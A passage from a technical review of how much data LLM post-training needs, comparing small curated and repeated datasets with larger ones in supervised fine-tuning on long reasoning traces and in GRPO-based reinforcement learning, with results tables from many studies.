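On average, the new last layer recovered 58 percent of the chat models' improvement in maths and 78 percent in truthfulness. It recovered all of their improvement on toxic and harmful requests. In one maths problem that the modified base model still got wrong, a customer spends $204, $160 and $330 on pastries. The modified model set out the steps in the chat model's tidy style but gave the total as $894, while the chat model correctly gave $694.

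LIMA's examples recovered much less of the improvement. They raised the larger model's maths score from 6.6 to 11.4 percent, compared with 22.6 for the new last layer and 32.4 for the full chat model. They also made both base models' answers slightly more harmful. LIMA's training set had only 13 examples with toxic or malicious prompts, which was probably too few.

The 58 and 78 percent figures depend on the assumption that style is located in the last layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to single out that layer, since a change to earlier layers can also be small and simple. *Represented but misread* (2026) presents evidence of post-training changes that involved early layers and affected the substance of a model's judgements. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents text but not for the model as a whole.

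### Choosing part of a larger dataset

Many researchers have looked for small subsets of existing datasets that work as well as the whole. In *RAISE*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2025) train a small scoring model to choose the most useful examples at each step of fine-tuning. This model learns from how much each choice improves performance on practice questions for the target tests.

On Alpaca's 52,000 examples, RAISE worked with 1 percent of the usual number of training updates. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 52.7 before fine-tuning, 54.3 after training on the full dataset and 55.5 with RAISE. The model scored 54.2 after training on a random 1 percent of the data, so most of Alpaca evidently added very little on these tests.

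Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on Tulu 3, a newer and better dataset. The second column of scores below shows the average of the three multiple-choice tests.

| Training data | All four tests | Multiple-choice tests | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.1 | 62.0 | 42.6 |
| Random 1% | 58.3 | 62.9 | 44.6 |
| RAISE, 1% | 59.7 | 63.4 | 48.6 |
| Random 5% | 59.9 | 63.3 | 49.7 |
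| RAISE, 5% | 62.8 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| All of Tulu 3 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 54.7 |

None of the six selection methods tested, including random choice, matched training on the full dataset when they used only 1 percent of it. Most of the shortfall was in maths. RAISE achieved about four-fifths of the full dataset's improvement on the multiple-choice tests but only half in maths, which fits the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more examples. With 5 percent of the data, RAISE and one other method did slightly better than the full dataset.

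The RAISE percentages refer to training updates. Because the method chooses examples again at every step, it can use more distinct examples than a fixed subset of the same nominal size. It also takes about 1.9 times as much compute as training on the full dataset, mostly because it has to run the fine-tuning many times to learn which examples to choose. Lv and colleagues evaluate RAISE on the same tests it selects examples for, so part of its advantage comes from the examples' relevance to those tests.

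A selected subset has fewer examples than the full dataset, and they are usually better on average. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 good answers and 40,000 bad ones. Training on only the good ones will probably give a better model, but that doesn't show that 10,000 is enough, because another 40,000 good answers might have helped even more. Part of the "less is more" effect therefore comes from removing bad examples, and that part would shrink as datasets improve. The contrast between Alpaca and Tulu 3 fits this explanation.

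Two other studies found that training on a selected subset can beat training on all the data. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) chose 10,000 examples from several datasets and found that selection helped most on the noisier ones. On one of these, the selected examples raised the average score over full-dataset training by 4.9 points for a Llama model and 3.3 for a Qwen model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that a selected 10 percent of a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 beat the full set on nearly every test. It attributes this to redundancy and noise in the rest of the data.

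Careful selection can help even when the dataset is already good. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 of Tulu 3's 939,000 examples for quality and variety. Qwen models of three sizes did better on average when fine-tuned on this subset than on the full dataset or a random 50,000 examples. This agrees with RAISE's result at 5 percent, but the subset was 50 times the size of LIMA's. The method's advantage over other selection methods was larger on subjective tests than on objective ones.

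Such gains are not easy to reproduce. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested popular selection methods across different datasets, budgets and benchmarks. The methods often failed to beat random choice consistently, and selection could cost more than fine-tuning on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports much the same for subsets of 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested methods on datasets of up to 6 million examples. Many got worse as the scale grew, but one beat random choice by about two points on average when it selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

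Few of these studies test the effect of adding more examples of the same quality. LIMA's quantity test did and found no gain, but the grading took layout into account. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) increased the number of new examples from 5,000 to 15,000 on two specialised subjects, leasing and security. The loss on unseen examples fell by about 20 percent for leasing and 8 percent for security, and the gains were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

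However, a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. During LIMA's training, the loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose while ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers improved.

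## Fine-tuning on long reasoning: repeating a few examples or adding more

LIMA's examples averaged about 750 tokens. Examples that teach a model to solve hard problems in maths, science or programming are much longer, with thousands of tokens of working before the answer. Researchers disagree about how many of these a model needs. In one experiment, 400 examples repeated 128 times gave a much better model than 51,200 examples used once. In others, models were still improving with more than a million examples.

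### What a long reasoning example contains

A long reasoning example consists of a problem, a reasoning trace and a final answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace for a problem from AIME, an American high-school maths competition. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The problem asks how many stack sizes, up to 2,024 counters, let the second player force a win. The trace works through small stacks one at a time and finds that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 counters. It then counts 404 multiples of 5 and 405 numbers that are 2 more than a multiple of 5, for an answer of 809.

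Many traces also contain wrong turns and corrections, which makes them long. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 11,600 tokens in a sample of its traces, about 15 times the length of a LIMA example. Few people would write out that much reasoning, so a stronger model, called the teacher, usually writes the traces.

The length of the reasoning traces seems to matter. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher model reconsidered its work, the average trace shrank to about 330 tokens. A model trained on the shortened traces scored 5 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 34 percent for one trained on the originals. Dropping every trace longer than 8,192 tokens lowered the score to 22 percent, although this also left fewer examples.

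### The case for a thousand examples

Two projects in early 2025 applied LIMA's approach to reasoning. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then drew 1,000 questions across 50 subjects from the rest, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50 percent. LIMO used around 1,000 difficult problems that its developers selected by hand.

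The s1 team also trained the same model on 1,000 random examples from its pool, and on the whole pool. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

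Training on the selected examples worked about as well as training on the whole pool, which took 56 times as much GPU time. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one.

The random 1,000 examples are a better test of quantity because their average quality is roughly the same as the pool's. Going from 1,000 random examples to all 59,000 raised the AIME score by nearly 17 points, so more data of the same kind probably helped. Careful selection achieved most of that improvement with far fewer examples.

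DeepSeek had fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. Its traces came from DeepSeek's R1 rather than Gemini, and the choice of teacher can matter a great deal. Guha and colleagues report that the s1 model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 60 percent when R1's traces replaced Gemini's for the same 1,000 questions. The s1 model trained on R1's traces matched DeepSeek's model on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond but was still 16 points behind on AIME 2024. That gap is large, but small differences between the two models mean little because the scores come from different test set-ups.

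### Four hundred examples against 51,200

The strongest evidence for repeating a small set comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026). They started with Olmo 3's SFT data, kept traces of up to 10,000 tokens, and drew nested subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples.

Each update used one example, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of passes. With 51,200 updates, a model can train on 51,200 examples once, 3,200 examples 16 times or 400 examples 128 times, with about the same compute. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The figures in brackets are the share of answer tokens in the training data that the finished model predicts correctly.

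| Passes | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (76%) | 15.0% (77%) | 8.4% (77%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92%) | 33.4% (92%) | 29.1% (96%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98%) | 37.6% (98%) | 25.7% (100%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

For Olmo 3 7B, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so a poorly tuned baseline doesn't explain the gap. Repetition also caused less forgetting on a test of general knowledge than a single pass over more examples.

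Much of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. Olmo 3 7B finished only 24 percent of its answers after a single pass and about 89 percent after 32 passes. An unfinished answer has no final result to mark, which explains how the single-pass model could score 11.5 percent on GPQA, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options.

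Most of the gain on GPQA from repeating examples came from the model finishing more of its answers. After one pass over 51,200 examples, it finished 31 percent of its answers and got 43 percent of those right. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 99 percent and got 41 percent of those right. Its reasoning may still have improved, since the answers it finished after one pass could have been to easier questions.

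A single pass is also a weak baseline, since developers usually make several. Olmo 3's own SFT run used two passes, and LIMO's used 15. In the experiment, Olmo 3 7B averaged 22.6 percent after two passes over 25,600 examples, still much lower than after 16 passes over 3,200. But the budget was capped at 51,200 updates, enough for only one pass over the largest subset, so the experiment can't show how well 16 passes over all 51,200 examples would have worked.

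### Memorisation as a stopping signal

As with LIMA, the model's own answers got better even as its loss on unseen examples rose. The rising loss was therefore not a good reason to stop training here, although developers often stop at that point because it usually means that the model is memorising its data at the expense of learning anything general.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest measuring memorisation directly. After some training, the developer runs the model on a fixed sample of its training examples and measures the share of tokens for which its top prediction is correct. In the experiments, this share depended mainly on the number of passes through the data and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Test accuracy stopped improving once the share was close to 100 percent.

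The signal is useful because the best number of passes varies between models. Qwen3 4B memorised its data fastest and did best with eight passes. By 128 passes, its score had fallen from 29.1 to 12.4 percent, so the recipe that worked well for Olmo 3 7B would have been a poor choice for this model.

Each run in the experiment had a learning-rate schedule planned for its full length, so the results don't directly test stopping a longer run early. Memorisation also indicates only when to stop repeating the examples a developer already has. A model that has completely memorised 400 examples can still benefit from training on 4,000.

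Nobody has a good explanation yet for why memorising the training data helps on new problems. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, which would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they treat the question as open.

### From 36,000 examples to 2.2 million

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found large gains from adding data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of maths and programming problems, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped improving.

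The first four datasets had one answer per prompt, so they grew only through new prompts. Adding 16,000 maths prompts between the third and fourth raised the AIME 2024 score by 4 points and the AIME 2025 score by 2. Later datasets had several answers per prompt. The last one contained 383,000 prompts with an average of about six answers each. Its prompts were similar to those in the dataset before it, but it had nearly twice as many answers per prompt, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3 to 49.3 percent.

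To compare the two ways of adding data, Liu and colleagues fitted the average accuracy on four tests with the formula

accuracy = a × log₂(prompts) + b × log₂(answers per prompt) + c.

They first rescaled the two logarithms so that both varied by the same amount across the datasets. The fit gave a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, which suggests that new prompts helped more than new answers. This estimate is rough because the team fitted three constants to seven points. Extra answers are still useful, since a teacher can always write another one, while new prompts get harder to find.

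Accuracy also rose with each pass up to the fifth and levelled off between the fifth and sixth. This happened on both of the largest datasets, so a single pass was not enough even with more than a million examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that repetition may help because the model memorises the traces more closely and so makes fewer small errors when it answers a question. Those errors can build up over thousands of tokens because the model is then continuing its own text, whereas during fine-tuning it always continues the teacher's.

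OpenThoughts fine-tuned a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on up to 1.2 million examples. The table compares the model before fine-tuning with versions trained on 100,000 examples and on the full set.

| Test | Before | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |

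The first 100,000 examples brought most of the improvement on all four tests. The next 1.1 million examples added 12 to 15 points on the AIME problems but only 1 to 3 on the other two tests. They also raised the score on a programming test from 43.7 to 64.5 percent. Whether more data seems worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on which tests a developer uses.

### Better questions, answers and teachers

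Guha and colleagues also ran more than 1,000 smaller experiments, mostly with 31,600 examples each, to learn what makes a good reasoning dataset. Choosing better questions helped. For programming, questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for a mixture of 16 sources. Choosing the hardest questions, or those that drew the longest answers from another model, added roughly another 4 to 6 points over choosing at random.

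Filtering the answers did much less. The team generated 63,200 answers, tried several ways of picking the better half, and compared the results with a random half. Training on the random half gave an average score of 41.6 percent on maths problems, and training on the half picked using a language model as a checker gave 40 percent. No filter clearly improved on using all the answers, so the team left the answers in the final dataset unfiltered. This may not hold for larger models. On the project's first dataset, removing answers that failed a check lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average by about 3 points but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's by more than 2.

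The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. Students trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with maths. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced much weaker students than either. Developers therefore have to test traces on the student, because the teacher's own test scores can be misleading.

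With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, training on 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked about as well as training on one answer to each of 31,600 questions. This fits well with the repetition experiment, because the model trains on each of the 2,000 questions many times, though with a different solution each time. The final dataset also has 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples needed only about 75,000 questions.

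### Why the results can all be true

The studies held different things fixed.

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Guha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | fixed, at most 51,200 | grew with the dataset | grew with the dataset |
| Passes | 1 to 256 | until accuracy levelled off, about 5 or 6 | 5, or 7 to 13 for the smallest sets |
| Unique examples | 200 to 51,200 | 36,000 to 2.2 million | about 300 to 1.2 million |
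| Teacher | those behind Olmo 3's SFT data | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| Base model | Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Tests | AIME, GPQA | AIME, programming | maths, programming, science |

The repetition experiment compares ways of dividing a small, fixed amount of training between new examples and repeats. The other two test the effect of adding examples and also training for longer. Five passes over 2.2 million examples is about 11 million examples processed, more than 200 times as many as in the largest runs of the repetition experiment. With that much training, a model can train on many different examples and repeat each one several times.

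In the larger studies, more data also meant more updates. With the published settings, a run on 1,000 OpenThoughts examples makes about 73 updates, and one on 31,600 makes about 1,230. Part of the larger set's advantage may therefore come from longer training, which would also be possible on the small set with more passes.

A second experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained Olmo 3 7B on maths solutions from either a strong teacher with 8 billion parameters or a weak one with 0.6 billion. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

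| Passes | Examples | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 25.4% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 3,200 | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 400 | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 800 | 30.1% | 20.2% |

With the strong teacher, four times as many examples raised the score by 8 to 9 points when the number of passes stayed the same. The extra updates alone don't explain this gain, because 1,600 examples with 16 passes did better than 800 with 32, and both use the same number of updates (last two rows). With the weak teacher, extra examples added almost nothing at either number of passes.

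Repeating examples is a better use of training than adding new ones until the model has nearly memorised its data. After that, new examples help more, provided they come from a good teacher model. This agrees with the AceReason-Nemotron results, where more data kept helping after further passes had stopped being useful.

A thousand well-chosen examples can produce a large gain, at least in a strong base model like the one s1 used. Further examples can still help, and there is fairly strong evidence that they help a lot on hard maths problems. A small set is therefore useful to a team with little data or computing time, but a developer trying to build the best possible model has good reason to keep collecting examples.

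### Does the wider literature agree?

Yu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) review the research on this kind of training in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They conclude that reasoning depends less on the quantity of data than on its structure and quality. They cite s1 and LIMO, as well as a study in which ten examples were enough in an extreme setting and another in which more fine-tuning data sometimes made models worse. They also agree that several passes over the data matter.

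The review is less decisive about quantity than it sounds. Most of the work it cites shows that small sets can produce large gains, which is consistent with the larger studies. Its discussion of quantity leaves out AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 and the OpenThoughts scaling results, the strongest evidence for using larger sets. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that many findings in the field are only correlations. Longer traces, for example, may help because of their length, or because they come from harder problems or a different teacher.

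Several studies in the review, however, found that an early SFT checkpoint was a better starting point for RL than a later one with higher scores. If they are right, a developer who plans to use RL may want to stop SFT well before the model has memorised its examples. RL can also make up for some missing SFT data. When Liu and colleagues applied RL to models trained on their fifth and seventh datasets, the gap on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6.

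## Reinforcement learning: few prompts, many sampled answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, so a developer can get a lot of training out of a small set of prompts. In one experiment, training on a single maths problem raised a model's scores about as much as training on 1,209 problems.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath model. One step works as follows:

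1. The training program takes a prompt, such as the problem about the boiling point of water at 2,400 metres.
2. The model writes a group of G answers to it, often 8 or 16.
3. A grader gives each answer a reward, here 1 if the final answer is 92 and 0 if it is not.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
5. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

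Real runs process many prompts in each step and limit how far one update can change the probability of any token.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

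### Which prompts are worth sampling

If p is the model's chance of solving a prompt, the reward for one answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) shows that the expected squared size of the update is proportional to this variance. The table also gives the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward, which is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

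| Chance of solving the prompt | Variance | Same reward for all 8 answers | Same reward for all 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost never |

A prompt that the model solves half the time has about 25 times the variance of one it solves 1% of the time. The last column shows that a developer can still use very hard prompts by sampling many more answers to each.

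The benefit of half-solved prompts depends partly on the algorithm. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare results more weight. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a group of eight answers, one of which is right. After the division, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The average size of the advantages is then about two-thirds of that in an evenly split group, compared with less than half without the division.

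In either version, the most useful prompts change as the model improves, and developers can update their selection in several ways. The most direct is to sample answers, discard the prompts whose answers all got the same reward, and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts which prompts will give mixed results before the model answers them. It splits each batch between prompts that gave mixed results last time and prompts whose success rate is uncertain. For the latter, it estimates the success rate from similar prompts, using the model's internal representation of the text to measure similarity.

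They compared the methods on a set of about 17,000 maths problems. The scores are averages over six maths tests.

| Method | Answers, 1.5B model | Score | Answers, 7B model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 573,000 | 37.0 | 369,000 | 45.2 |
| Sample, then discard | 1,260,000 | 38.0 | 768,000 | 45.6 |
| LEEPS | 573,000 | 39.2 | 369,000 | 47.5 |

Sampling and discarding required about twice as many answers for a gain of at most one point. Prediction did better without extra answers. An earlier prediction method also found plenty of prompts with mixed results, but it repeatedly chose them from a narrow part of the dataset.

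Baroian and Berger tried reusing prompts more deliberately. Their method stores prompts that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time and fills up to three-quarters of each batch from this store, starting with those closest to 50 percent. The model writes new answers each time. In tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 8 billion, accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary sampling, but then it levelled off and the ordinary run caught up. They attribute this to settings that reused prompts too aggressively. They also point out that a model trained only on prompts of medium difficulty might forget how to solve easy ones, and that hard prompts never get the chance to become useful.

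### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the dataset to a single problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in maths, and filled each batch with 128 copies of that problem.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
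| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

A separate set of 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7 percent, hardly any better than two.

The single problem used to get these scores was about geometry. Another that worked well was to calculate wind speed from the wind's pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do nearly all of this problem, and when it made a mistake, it was usually only in the cube root at the end. The answer key even has a small rounding error, giving 12.8 where 12.7 is more accurate.

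To choose their problems, Wang and colleagues first trained a model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one varied during training. A developer who had to do this for every model would save nothing. However, the choice did not matter very much. Training on a single problem raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points for 12 of the 14 problems they tried. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two.

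The model was solving its one training problem nearly every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising long afterward. When it trained on the geometry problem, its average test score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. One likely reason is that the model still made occasional mistakes it could learn from. If it is right 99 percent of the time, about 10 of the 128 groups of answers in a step still contain a mistake. The model did eventually overfit. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, though its answers to test problems were still normal.

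Training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to vary its output. When Wang and colleagues trained with only this bonus and no reward for correct answers, the MATH500 score still rose from 36.0 to 63.4 percent, about 70 percent of the full gain. They also found that much of the improvement, with one problem or with 1,209, came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, although the sail problem still produced a clear gain beyond formatting. The single problem and the large set may have produced similar scores partly because both mostly brought out what the model could already do.

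Pang and colleagues found a much larger difference between small and large training sets. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on two problems, which it solved in about one and about seven of eight attempts, respectively. They compared the result with training on the 1,209 problems that Wang and colleagues used.

| Test | Tries allowed | Before RL | 2 problems | 1,209 problems |
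|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 37.6% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 1 | 34.5% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 64 | 94.9% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| MATH500 | 1 | 45.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| MATH500 | 64 | 94.3% | 95.5% | 93.1% |

Training on two problems worked about as well as training on 1,209 when the model had 64 tries at each problem. The larger set worked much better when the model had only one try, which is what most users give it. Pang and colleagues stopped training after 500 steps, while the best single-problem runs by Wang and colleagues took nearly 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

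Their argument for pairing a hard problem with an easy one is less convincing. The pair beat two problems of the kind Wang and colleagues favoured on most measures, but not on MATH500 with one try. The result also depended on a modified reward weighting. Without it, the score on AIME 2025 with eight tries fell from 22.2 to 16.3 percent. But according to the formula in *Beyond Variance*, this weighting almost cancels out when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so a difference that large may be noise between runs.

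### Why the base model matters

Most of these experiments use Qwen models on maths, and the results look different in other settings. Wang and colleagues also tested other models, and the table shows average scores across their six maths tests.

| Model | Before RL | 1 problem | 2 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 41.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 19.8% |

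A tiny set also matched the large one on Llama, but only because neither helped much. The larger set did help more with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, training on one problem raised this model's score from 60.9 to 71.6 percent, and training on 1,209 raised it to 80.6. The model had presumably already learned to format its answers and reason at length, which would leave less for a single problem to bring out.

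Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. Before any RL, they measured how often a model gets at least one right answer in several attempts, and used this to judge how familiar the model is with a kind of task. RL on a single example can match RL on a full dataset when the model is already good at the task, but it fails on unfamiliar tasks, even where RL on the full dataset succeeds. On one set of logic puzzles, full-dataset RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent. Early in that training, the model often got every answer in a batch wrong, so if it had been trained on only one such puzzle, it would have had nothing to learn from.

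Some of Qwen's familiarity with maths may come from having seen the test problems. Given the first 80 percent of an AMC 2023 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 49 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. But both models also knew some logic tasks well and showed no sign of having memorised them, and on those tasks both behaved as Qwen did on maths. Wu and colleagues therefore don't think memorisation explains the pattern.

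The base model also matters when prompts are plentiful. On a reasoning task in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 91 percent after RL, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27 percent. Baroian and Berger warn researchers against relying on Qwen2.5-Math alone, because its scores rise so easily that methods look better than they are. The LEEPS results and the two-problem results in *Beyond Variance* both come entirely from that family.

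### How often a prompt can repeat

Most developers have more than one problem to train on, so a more practical question is whether 2,000 problems used 25 times work as well as 50,000 used once. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by fixing the total number of problems processed and varying how many were distinct. They took smaller subsets of the dataset with the same spread of difficulty, repeated each subset until it reached the same total, and kept the problems in order from easy to hard.

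Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to performance on 500 held-out problems. At 100 repetitions, the model clearly overfitted. Across the study, the total amount of training mattered much more than the number of distinct problems. Repetition probably does little harm here because the model writes new answers on each pass, so it never trains on exactly the same text twice.

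*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports signs of overfitting somewhat sooner, in a model trained to write programs that a checker can prove correct, with eight attempts per prompt. Over about 13 passes, the reward on training prompts kept rising, but the reward on unseen prompts peaked and then fell behind. The safe number of passes probably depends on the task and the size of the dataset, so 25 is a rough guide at best.

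Different baselines may explain why 100 repetitions did harm in Tan and colleagues' experiments, while Wang and colleagues could use a single problem more than 200,000 times. Tan and colleagues compared repeated problems with fresh ones. Wang and colleagues compared their single problem with a set of 1,209, each of which had been repeated about 120 times by that run's best checkpoint. This repetition could have hidden some of the benefit of more problems. The 7,500-problem set avoids this objection because it was repeated only about 20 times, and it did no better than two problems on that particular model.

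Tan and colleagues also found a regular relationship between training and errors. If L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong and D is the amount of data, then

log L = −k × log D + E,

where k measures how quickly a model of a given size learns and E is a constant. If k were 0.1, doubling the data would cut errors by about 7 percent. Larger models had a higher k, but the increase slowed above 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, even though their scores were lower than Qwen's. That check covered the formula and not the effect of repetition, which they tested only on Qwen.

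### Longer runs on the same prompts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, is the largest published study of RL scaling. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. The study added compute but kept the prompts fixed, with nearly all runs using the same 52,000 or so maths problems. A typical training step sampled 16 answers to each of 48 problems, so one pass through the set took about 1,100 steps.

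They describe progress with an S-shaped curve. If R₀ is the success rate at the start and C is the compute used so far, the success rate on held-out problems is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

A is the ceiling that the model approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway there, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, for example, a run would be 90 percent of the way to its ceiling at three times C_mid. The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, correctly predicted the second half. The ceiling was about 65 percent.

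ScaleRL leaves groups of answers with identical rewards out of the update and permanently drops any problem that the model has solved at least 90 percent of the time. Both choices raised the performance ceiling, since easy problems tend to stay easy and only take up room in the batch. Sampling more answers for fewer problems made almost no difference. Runs with 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per problem followed nearly the same curve when the total number of answers per step stayed the same.

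Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues showed that a model can keep improving on 52,000 prompts over a very long run, but they did not test whether more prompts would raise the ceiling too, and leave that question to future work.

In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and shrank the prompt set during training. They began with SFT on 470,000 programming examples, then ran RL on about 9,000 problems, sampling eight answers to each. Next they trained on the 72 hardest problems from another collection of 175, then the 50 hardest, and finally the 25 hardest. They sampled either 64 or 80 answers to each of these problems (*DRIVE* gives both figures).

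| Training | LiveCode, August to November | LeetCode contests | Codeforces contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.2% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| RL on the 9,000 problems only | 67.6% | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| RL on the hardest problems only | 63.6% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Both RL stages | 69.9% | 65.3% | 18.2% |

Training on the hardest problems helped most on Codeforces, the most difficult test, and the model did well on every test only when it had already trained on the larger set. This fits the calculation above, in which larger groups make problems that a model rarely solves usable for training. But the Codeforces test has only 33 problems, so the gain from 11.5 to 18.2 percent means about two more problems solved each time the model attempts the full test.

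### More kinds of task

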